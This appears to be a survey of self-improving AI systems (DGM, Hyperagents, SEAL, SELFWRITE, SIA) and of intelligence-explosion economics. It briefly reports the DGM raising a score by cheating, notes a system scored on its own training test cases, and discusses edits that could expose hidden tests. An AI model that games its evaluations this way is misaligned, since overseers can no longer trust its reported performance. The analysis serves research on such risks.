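Without the archive, the DGM made almost no progress. The third row, where the first agent made every edit, matters most for recursion. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A fixed improver therefore accounts for most of the gain, and letting the improver change added 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5 percent to 51.3 percent.

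Some of the full system's advantage over the version with a fixed improver may have come from spending more. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver version cost about $10,000. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

Higher scores also don't guarantee better programming, and in a separate experiment the DGM raised a score by cheating.

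### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) depends on the same agent doing the coding tasks and rewriting its own code. This does not work outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at rewriting its own code. The DGM also relies on a diagnosis step that people wrote specifically for coding and that the system cannot edit.

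Jenny Zhang, who led the DGM work, addressed both limits with a new team. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts two agents into a single editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, or improver, rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent's instructions amounted to one sentence telling it to modify any part of the code. It could examine earlier agents and their results to decide what to change. The archive and the method of choosing parents stayed much as they were in the DGM.

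On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark, although it had no diagnosis step designed for coding. The team then ran it for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for a human-designed reviewing agent. But when the first meta agent made every edit, accuracy in the typical run was still zero after 100 iterations.

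The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so it got no credit even when its judgement might have been right. Part of the rise to 71 percent came from fixing the format.

The improver changed in ways that nobody had specified. It wrote code to track scores across generations and kept a memory of what it had tried. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 had the best accuracy on papers but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced, so the next step should combine the two.

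### Did the improver get better?

To find out, the team took improvers that had developed on papers and robots and gave them the new task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. An agent's score was how often its grades matched those of human experts. The team ran each of the four combinations of original and transferred parts for 50 iterations. It kept the improver fixed throughout so that the result would depend on the improver's existing skill. The table gives the median gain over five runs, in percentage points.

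| Improver | Task agent | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Original | Transferred | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Transferred | Original | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 63 | 54 to 63 |

The first and third rows differ only in the improver, so comparing them is a swap test. The later improver was clearly better on a subject it had never worked on. In a similar test, the improvers the DGM produced gained nothing on mathematics grading, even after people had adapted its diagnosis step to papers and robots.

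The size of the gain is less informative. The starting agents again scored zero because of the output format, so an improver that fixes the format immediately gets a large jump. The 62 points are evidence that the later improver could get a new task working at all, which the original usually failed to do in 50 iterations, but not that it was many times better at the harder improvements that follow.

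A longer run suggests that starting with a better improver gives the system a head start but little lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues let the improver keep changing for 200 iterations, starting once from the transferred agents and once from the original. The final scores were 64 and 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and they point out that the model, the tasks and the evaluation were all fixed. The rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments, but they let the system edit it in a preliminary side experiment.

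### Models that write their own training data

None of the systems described so far change the model's weights. The easiest way for a model to change its own weights is to write training material for gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, which updates a model's weights using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. Gradient descent then trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage and trains on the ones that led to the best answers, so it gradually gets better at writing material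 it can learn from.

After this training, the share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent. Its own material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The outer loop rewards only explanations that work well for the model being trained, which may differ from explanations that are good in general.

A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. Each self-edit specified training settings, such as the learning rate, and ways to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids. On the test puzzles, 72.5 percent of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before the outer loop's training. The test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the figures are 29 and 8 out of 40. The team had also picked puzzles that it knew this small model could solve with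 the right settings. Settings designed by people still did better than the self-edits.

In SEAL, a self-edit consists only of training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rewrites the scaffold. SEAL's outer loop does make the model better at writing self-edits, but people designed that loop and the model cannot alter it.

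SEAL still needs passages and questions from outside. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which the model makes up its own practice tasks, all of them about short computer programs. There are three kinds:

- Deduction: given a program and an input, work out the output.
- Abduction: given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

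The model proposes a programming task after seeing examples of earlier ones. A computer runs the proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. This run also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to write one. The same model then tries to solve the tasks, and reinforcement learning updates its weights. The model therefore influences which tasks it practises, but the program's output determines which answers are correct. Getting better at programming puzzles does not keep a model safe, and other researchers later found that safety declined after this kind of training.

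### Models that write the weight edit directly

In SEAL and Absolute Zero, the model influences what it learns from, but gradient descent calculates every change to the weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SELFWRITE, a system in which the model writes a program that calculates the new weights without gradient descent.

One experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on mathematics problems. In each generation, the current model first answered 500 problems four times each. It then worked in eight separate sessions, where it could read its answers, inspect its weights and try out calculations. Each session produced one program, which produced one candidate edit.

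One method, which the instructions suggested to the model, shows how such an edit works. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The program averages a layer's activations over problems the model got wrong, does the same for problems it got right, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction d that distinguishes failure from success. The program then changes the layer's weight matrix W to

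W′ = W − α d dᵀ W

which reduces the layer's output along d. If α is 1, the layer produces nothing in that direction, and if α is 0.5, it produces half as much as before. The hope is that whatever goes along with wrong answers also helps to cause them, which may or may not be true. A test therefore has to decide.

SELFWRITE scores all eight candidate edits on 500 hidden "gate" problems and adds the best one to the weights if the edited model beats the current model. The new model then writes the next generation of edits. An edit can change a matrix by at most a tenth of the matrix's overall size, and the edit's rank, the number of independent directions it changes, cannot exceed 64.

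Over five generations, the gains on the gate problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. Because the fifth generation brought no gain, the fourth model stayed in place under the acceptance rule. On 500 test problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent without any gradient training.

That is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, a small gain from a single run, so the experiment needs repeating. The gate score rose by more, 2.50 points, but some of that probably came from picking the best of eight noisy results each time. The experiment shows that a model can write a working edit to its own weights, but not that the edited models were better editors, because there was no comparison run in which the original model wrote all the edits.

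### Does the model know what it is editing?

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *Self-WSP*, using a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model read some of its own weights and proposed simple changes, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program kept the changes that helped on practice questions.

In the best results, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.8 to 62.2 percent, and one successful edit on a harder set, MATH500, changed only 16 numbers. But the model's explanations often had nothing to do with its edits. One explanation consisted entirely of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question.

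Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. In one version of the set-up, the best model from random search scored 32.8 percent on GSM8K and the best from self-editing scored 31.9. A frozen editor, which kept the original weights while only the copy answering the questions changed, also did about as well on average. On MATH500, however, self-editing reached 17.3 percent, while random search with the same budget found no improvement. They did not try random search in the version that produced the 62.2 percent result.

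Random edits worked so well because this model had an unusual fault. On about 90 percent of questions, it repeated itself until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Almost any change that broke the repetition would raise the score.

SELFWRITE's model is over 30 times larger, had far better tools for analysing its weights and had no such obvious fault, so its edits may well have involved more insight. Some evidence suggests that a capable editor makes a difference. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the same small model, its best version scored 49.5 percent on MATH500, compared with 32.2 percent for the best self-edited version. Still, a claim of recursive self-editing is hard to assess without the random search and the frozen editor, and both checks are easy to run.

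### Changing code and weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. After each round of attempts, a feedback agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record and either rewrites the scaffold of a second agent or starts reinforcement learning on that agent's model, gpt-oss-120b. If it starts training, it also picks the algorithm. The training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

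The team tried SIA on three tasks: assigning Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges, writing a fast program for a graphics chip, and removing noise from measurements of gene activity. On each task, the feedback agent began by updating the scaffold and switched to updating the weights when progress stalled. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold | Scaffold and weights | Earlier best |
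|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (% correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 45.0 |
| Graphics chip program (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene activity (accuracy score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The most striking result is the chip one, where changes to the scaffold hardly helped, but the program's running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after weight training. A faster program is useful however the system found it, so this result does not depend on a separate test set.

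The 70.1 percent result on criminal charges is hard to trust. During weight training, the model wrote classification programs, and SIA rewarded it according to how well they did on the same test cases used to calculate that score. Accuracy on new cases could therefore be much lower.

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold can supply, but their gene-activity result is a poor example. The improvement came from two lines of code that replaced negative values with zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers, since a cell cannot contain a fraction of a molecule. An engineer could have put those lines in the scaffold, so the scaffold search's failure to find them reflects a limit of the search rather than of scaffolds. The researchers also did not test weight training alone, which would have shown whether the scaffold changes were still needed.

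SIA is not recursive, because its feedback agent never edits itself or gets better at choosing between the two actions. The team suggests training the agent across many tasks as a next step.

### What each system can change

Each of these systems has a boundary between the parts it can edit and the parts it cannot.

| System | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | Its hardware, or any code where it cannot prove that the change helps |
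| STOP | The improver's code and the prompts in it | GPT-4, the tasks, the scoring and the computing limits |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The models, the diagnosis step, the archive rules, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The code of both the task agent and the improver, including memory and tools | The model, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
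| SEAL | Its training data, some training settings and, through these, its weights | The training procedure, the available settings and the test questions |
| Absolute Zero | Its practice tasks and, through these, its weights | The three kinds of task, the check that runs the code and the training procedure |
| SELFWRITE | Its weights, directly, within the size limits | The editing tools, the size limits, the gate problems and the acceptance rule |
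| SIA | The second agent's scaffold and added weights, and the training algorithm | The feedback agent, the original weights and the scoring |

None of the seven working systems can edit its own scoring, so all of them are bounded in the sense used earlier. Absolute Zero comes closest to an exception because the model writes the problems as well as the answers, but the correct answer is still whatever the program outputs when it runs.

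## How does changing a prompt differ from changing the system itself?

Prompts, scaffolds and weights are all stored in files, so a system that can write files could in principle change any of them. Suppose the coding assistant keeps submitting repairs without running the tests. There are four places to fix this:

- The prompt: add the sentence "Run the tests before you submit."
- The scaffold: make the program reject any repair until the tests have run.
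- The weights: train the model on examples in which it ran the tests first.
- The improver: have it check every failed job for skipped steps, so that it finds this fault and others like it.

The new sentence in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the training works only if the learned behavior carries over to new tasks. With the scaffold change, ordinary code runs the check whatever the model writes.

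| Change to | Behaviours it can reach | How long it lasts | Can people read it? | How to undo it | Does it alter the search for later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or memory | What the existing model can do when told | As long as the scaffold supplies the text | Yes, but its effects can be surprising | Restore the old text | Only if the improver reads it |
| Scaffold | Also whatever new tools, steps and checks allow | Until someone replaces the code | Yes, for a programmer | Restore the old code | Only if the improver uses that code |
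| Weights | Also behaviours that no practical prompt draws out | In every use of the model, until further training | Hardly at all | Reload a saved copy | Only if the improver runs on that model |
| Improver | Whatever the improver can edit | Its edits can outlast it | If it consists of text or code | Restore it, then deal with the edits it made | Yes |

The improver is made of prompts, code and weights, so changing a single sentence can change the improver. Promptbreeder's mutation prompts are an example, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves similar prompts. SIA, by contrast, trained an agent's weights without changing its improver.

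Better weights don't necessarily make a model better at improving scaffolds either. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks and found that strong and weak models wrote about equally useful scaffold updates. Updates from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, helped about as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed more in how much they gained from the updates. The weakest gained little because they often failed to call up the new material or to follow it once they had. This seems to conflict with STOP, where self-editing helped GPT-4 and hurt GPT-3.5. The reason may be that rewriting a search program is harder than writing advice about a task.

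The levels that the table lists separately adapt to one another in practice. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that keeps re-optimising the prompt with GEPA while reinforcement learning changes the weights. On a hard version of the HoVer benchmark, it reached 22.9 percent, compared with 18.7 for optimising the prompt first and training afterwards. Giving the trained model a prompt optimised for the original model lowered its accuracy from 21.2 to 17.9 percent. Restoring an old prompt therefore may not restore the old behaviour if the weights have changed since. Training can also turn a scaffold edit into a needless burden once the model has learned the behaviour that the edit used to produce, as *DarwinX* (2026) points out.

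### Measuring how far a change reaches

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three ways of changing a system's output: training its weights, revising its prompt, and picking the best of several outputs. The last is a common change to a system's scaffold, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a routine of this kind to its own code.

A policy π gives the probability π(y|x) that the system produces output y for task x. The starting policy is π₀. Each method has a policy class, which is the set of all the policies it can produce within a budget. The budget might be computing time for training, a number of samples for selection, or a maximum length for a prompt. The distance from the starting policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over tasks:

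d(π, π₀) = average over x of Σ π(y|x) × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The distance is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system favours outputs that it used to produce rarely. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. If a change makes the system always give an answer that it used to give one time in a thousand, the distance is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

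For picking the best of n samples, the distance is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and still only 5.9 for n = 1,000. The bound holds however good or bad the scorer is. Every output it can choose came from the original model, so selection cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. That alone limits the distance to log n, and a more careful calculation gives the tighter bound.

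Limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit how much it changes a model's behaviour. The four-word prompt "Answer only in Latin" can make the model produce text it would otherwise almost never write, while ten pages of style advice may change very little. Training can include a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and updated models' output distributions, so a weight change can come with a firmer limit on behavioural change than a one-line prompt edit.

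The distance d between π₀ and π matters because it limits how misleading a flawed score can become. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving from π₀ to π changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). This bound is often loose. For the best of 16 samples and M = 1, it is 0.96, nearly the whole range.

A greater distance doesn't always make a system more vulnerable to a flawed score. Suppose a system has three possible outputs, all worthless, but the scorer gives the second one full marks. The table shows how often each policy produces each output and how much the scorer overrates each policy on average.

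| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Distance (nats) | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Policy A is about 20 times as far from the starting policy as policy B, but A moves away from the scorer's mistake, while B moves towards it. If one method can produce only the starting policy and A, and another only the starting policy and B, the second method's worst case is worse (0.4 against 0.333), even though it can't move nearly as far.

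If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst case is at least as bad. This does not establish that weight training is always riskier than prompting. The rule applies only where a particular training method can reproduce everything a particular set of prompts can do, which would have to be shown. Even then, the training might never produce the worst policy available to it.

### The case that prompts are shallow

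A frozen model's weights already determine how it responds to every possible text, so a prompt can only select one of those responses. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviours the model can reach, and fine-tuning (further training for a task) as a change to that set.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that there is a limit to what prompting can make a model do. They count a task as solved if a single prompt makes the model assign a high enough probability to the required answer to every question. Their result covers transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and prompts whose length is at most a polynomial function of the answers' length. For some sets of questions, every transformer, whatever its weights, fails on at least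 one possible choice of answers, no matter which of these prompts it is given.

If a prompt is much shorter than the answer, its influence fades as the answer continues, so on average it barely helps. If it is far longer, it outweighs the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. A prompt whose length is in proportion to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some models.

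We can infer little from these theorems about the limits of prompting for useful work. They cover every possible answer, including strings with no pattern, while the answers people want usually have patterns. There are fewer short prompts than long strings, so most long strings have no short prompt that produces them, just as most have no short program that does.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested how far evolving the scaffold could improve two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, while those weights stayed frozen. On tasks not used in the search, the smaller model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.297, which was within the noise of the 0.323 the larger model scored with its original scaffold. A better scaffold thus helped the smaller model about as much as replacing it with one about twice the size. With an evolved scaffold of its own, however, the larger model scored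 0.442. Much of the smaller model's gain probably came from delivering an answer more often, since the share of tasks on which it did so rose from 55 to 90 percent.

Still, a search can level off before it reaches the model's limit. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), GEPA and a similar optimiser, OpenEvolve, made limited gains on two benchmarks. With the same budget, a system that built up a reusable record of insights and recurring failures did better. The limited gains were therefore due in part to the kind of text those optimisers wrote, not only to the model's abilities.

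### The case that the line is blurred

Text can have a very large effect on a frozen model, and training can then move that effect into the weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A small open model solved 9.4 percent of the puzzles. It then wrote notes on its earlier games, and with the best set in its context it solved 48.4 percent.

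The next step was to train a copy of the model that never saw the notes. The copy played the game, and at each step the original model, with the notes in its context, calculated its own probability for each possible next token. Training then reduced the KL divergence between the copy's probabilities and the original's, a quantity used in the comparison above only to measure how far a system had moved. After 50 training steps, the copy solved 53.9 percent of the puzzles without the notes. The test had 128 puzzles, so the rise from 48.4 percent is only seven puzzles and could be chance, but the copy clearly kept the benefit of the notes. Its score on a separate test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 82.8 to 82.4 percent.

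Some methods fall between the two levels. *SkillCore* (2026) describes one called LatentSkill, which converts a written skill into a small set of add-on weights that the scaffold loads when a task needs the skill. People can't read the add-on, but removing it is about as easy as deleting a paragraph from a prompt.

There is also a mathematical sense in which reading a prompt changes the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at the point where a transformer's attention layer, which gathers information from the context, passes a list of numbers to the next layer. Call the list a when the context is absent and a′ when it is present, and let W be the next layer's weight matrix. Removing the context and adding

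ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the weights gives the same result, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. In a ten-layer model trained on simple regression problems, the two calculations agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

The formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because any change in a layer's input can be rewritten as a change in its weights for that one input. ΔW also depends on a, which differs for each token, so in general no single fixed update matches the context's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed update that came close, but only in a one-layer model on regression problems.

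In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) argue that training makes a language model easier to program but doesn't increase what it can compute. They used an automated search to find a system prompt that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models correctly carry out all 1,857 rules of a universal computer, a simple machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. A small program around the model repeatedly feeds it the next piece of a growing text, which serves as the memory. They got the same result from untrained models with random weights by learning a suitable code for the machine's symbols.

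This is consistent with the ceiling theorem, which assumes that the prompt's length is limited and that the model has no room for intermediate work. It also doesn't mean that a prompt alone can make a weak model strong. An untrained model could in principle simulate the world's best model if someone put that model's weights into its memory, but it would be extremely slow, and all the skill would come from those weights.

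Tools make the distinction between changing a prompt and changing the system less clear in practice. If an agent can run commands, a prompt can lead it to write a script, save it and use it on every later job, which changes the scaffold. With access to the right hardware, the agent could also start a training run.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it may only bring out an ability the model already had rather than teach it something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for telling the two apart. The Self-WSP edits probably brought out an existing ability, since a small model that stops repeating itself can use mathematical skills it already had.

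### Better use of old resources, or access to new ones

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, draws a line that has nothing to do with prompts or weights. Let A stand for every source of answers that a system can consult, such as a database. C(A) is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program could solve using A, with no limit on time or memory. (A problem here covers infinitely many possible questions, such as whether any given number is prime.)

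Lu proves that if a system makes all its revisions by computation using only the source A, every problem it ends up able to solve was already in C(A). This holds even if the system rewrites its evaluator and its improver, because a single ordinary program could simulate its whole history, including every revision. If the system also gains access to a new source E, the limit becomes C(A ⊕ E), where A ⊕ E means both sources together.

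Two of Lu's examples show that changing the code and changing the resources are independent. In one, an agent stores more and more answers in a lookup table. It can keep getting faster forever without solving any problem outside C(A). In the other, an agent only passes questions to an outside source. Connecting it to a source whose answers no program could compute from A lets it solve new problems, although its code has not changed.

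A trained model is a finite file, and training its weights on a fixed set of data, like changing a prompt or code, does not take the system outside C(A).

Lu points out that the theorem sets no limit on practical improvement. C(A) ignores time, so a cheap laptop and a supercomputer belong to the same class if both have enough memory, and a model can improve in almost every way people value without leaving its class. The theory is more useful for identifying where a gain came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, learned to make better use of the resources it started with. If an edit to the coding assistant's scaffold opened a folder containing the hidden tests, its score might rise by as much, but because of new access. (Strictly, a finite list of answers would not enlarge C(A), since a program could contain the list, but anyone judging the improvement would still need to know about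 it.) *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly advises against describing an edit as just a short change to the text if its main effect is to expose an answer key.

### Differences of kind and of degree

A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so training changes how likely an output is, not whether it is possible. But training can make an answer routine even if it was previously so unlikely that no practical number of attempts and no prompt anyone could find would have produced it.

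Changing a prompt affects only the requests that include it, while changing a model's weights affects every use of the model. This difference in scope is clearer than any difference in how long the changes last, which depends mostly on who maintains the prompt or the model. A company can use the same standing instructions for years, and it can replace a model after a month.

Undoing a whole change to a prompt or to the system itself is easy if someone saved the old version. Undoing part of a change is much easier with text, because a person can delete the one bad lesson and keep the rest. Neither kind of undo affects a successor that has already trained on the system's output.

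The difference in readability is closer to one of kind than of degree. A reviewer can search a prompt for a copied answer or a forbidden instruction before anyone uses it, but has no comparable way to read a billion changed model weights. The reviewer still has to test the prompt to find out what it does.

Instructing a model also differs in kind from enforcing a rule in code, and using an existing resource differs in kind from gaining a new one. For recursion, the most important distinction is whether a change affects the improver, regardless of whether the change is to text, code or weights. An approval process that examined every weight update but let prompt edits through could miss the most consequential change, since one new sentence in the improver's instructions can influence every later version of the system.

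## Why might a self-improving system gain capability faster and faster?

A system can get better at improving itself without speeding up. MetaRSI's updated improver beat the original one, yet its gain per round still shrank. For progress to accelerate, a further condition has to hold, which is the third premise of this argument:

1. An AI system can find changes that make it more capable.
2. Some of the added capability is skill at finding further changes.
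3. Each gain makes the next gain at least as easy to find. (This premise does the work.)
4. The system does not run short of anything else it needs, such as computing power, data or time.
5. So its capability grows at a steady or rising rate until it nears some limit.

"As easy" means that the next gain of the same percentage takes no longer than the last one. Every gain makes the system more skilled, which helps with the next one, but it also uses up one of the better ideas, which makes the next one harder. Premise 3 holds only if skill rises at least as fast as difficulty.

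Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not defend this step. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Suppose the first cycle of self-improvement raises a system's capability by 10 percent. The table shows its capability as a multiple of the starting level, under three assumptions about later gains.

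| Later gains | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| All stay at 10 percent | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| Each is a tenth larger than the one before | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 |

If the percentage gain halves with each cycle, the total gain levels off near 21 percent, even though the system improves itself in every cycle. If the percentage gain stays constant, capability grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same number of cycles. If the percentage gain increases, growth accelerates, and later doublings take fewer cycles.

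The length of a cycle matters too. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two such researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The tipping point is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last.

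### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same balance as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes optimisation power as the effort put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make progress with that effort. Once a system works on itself, its own intelligence adds to the optimisation power.

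Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes out the simplest version. If I is the system's intelligence, its optimisation power is aI + b, where aI is its own contribution and b is the contribution of outside researchers. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, as cI + d, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

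and the right-hand side settles towards the fixed number a/c. The system then gains about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

Benthall argues that recalcitrance does rise, at least for prediction, which is part of most intelligent work. A system cannot improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it can collect better data only by interacting with the outside world. These limits cap how far a system can improve through software, but its improvement could accelerate for a long time before it came near them.

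In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the key quantity. An AI invests its thinking in better algorithms or faster computers, which let it think more or better, and it can then invest that thinking again. Yudkowsky compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor, and sketches three cases.

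- If k is well below one, self-improvement fizzles. Perhaps w units of work yield only log(w) units of improvement. With natural logarithms, a million units of work then yield 13.8, and reinvesting those 13.8 adds about 0.00001.
- If k is slightly above one, growth is roughly exponential, as in the world economy, and no single AI contributes much of the total.
- If k is far above one and the returns arrive quickly, the system's capability explodes.

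For the third case, Yudkowsky points out that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Human evolution also doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each substantial gain in intelligence. Both points are reasons to doubt that the history of human research is a good guide to k for an AI system, though neither provides a measurement of it.

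The reactor comparison also shows that the speed of growth depends on the timing of returns as well as their size. The first reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### The condition in research economics

Economists who study innovation have equations for this balance. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt a standard one to AI software. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, it is

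growth rate of S = S^(−β) × R^λ

- S is the level of AI software. It doubles with any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.
- R is research input, the effective amount of research under way at a given time.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With R fixed, each doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.
- λ measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at once. If λ is 0.6, doubling R raises the growth rate by only about 52 percent, because some of the work overlaps.

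If the research input R stays fixed, the growth rate of S falls as S rises. But if AI does all the research, R can rise in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1.

That version treats research as pure thinking. In practice, researchers also need computing power for experiments. Let L be cognitive labour, C the computing power for experiments, and α labour's share of research input:

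R = L^α × C^(1−α)

If L rises with S while C stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(αλ−β), and the condition becomes αλ/β > 1.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then λ/β = 1.2, and without the computing constraint each doubling of S takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With the constraint, at α = 0.5, αλ/β is only 0.6, and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, so the slowdown comes from the experiments that limited computing prevents.

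Both versions also assume full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still need people and the tasks depend on one another. Running more AI on the same chips then helps less and less, because the human tasks delay the rest. Lasting acceleration also requires the AI to become more capable, so that it takes over tasks that only people could do.

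### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past progress would not have sustained itself.

The reply is that those figures describe research whose results did not produce more researchers. A better crop variety, for example, does not increase the number of crop scientists. Better AI software can let the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as in the example where each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers.

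However, current agents may run out of ideas faster than people do. Cunningham and several others tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to make progress at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents' result comes from a single run and covers only one generation of agents, while the acceleration argument depends on how much further the next generation would get.

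### Do experiments need more computing power?

Much of the disagreement about an explosion driven by software alone is about whether cognitive labour can replace experiments. The formula with α assumes that it partly can. Suppose labour rises 900-fold while computing power stays fixed, and the two start with equal weight. With α = 0.5, research input rises 30-fold. It would rise about 450-fold if labour could fully replace experiments, and not at all if each piece of thinking needed its own experiment.

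Economists describe these cases with σ, the elasticity of substitution. It is high when one input can easily replace the other, 1 in the formula above, and near 0 when adding more of one input is no use without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from data on AI research. In its baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. In another model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about 0. The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both researchers who wrote the study, call its findings inconclusive.

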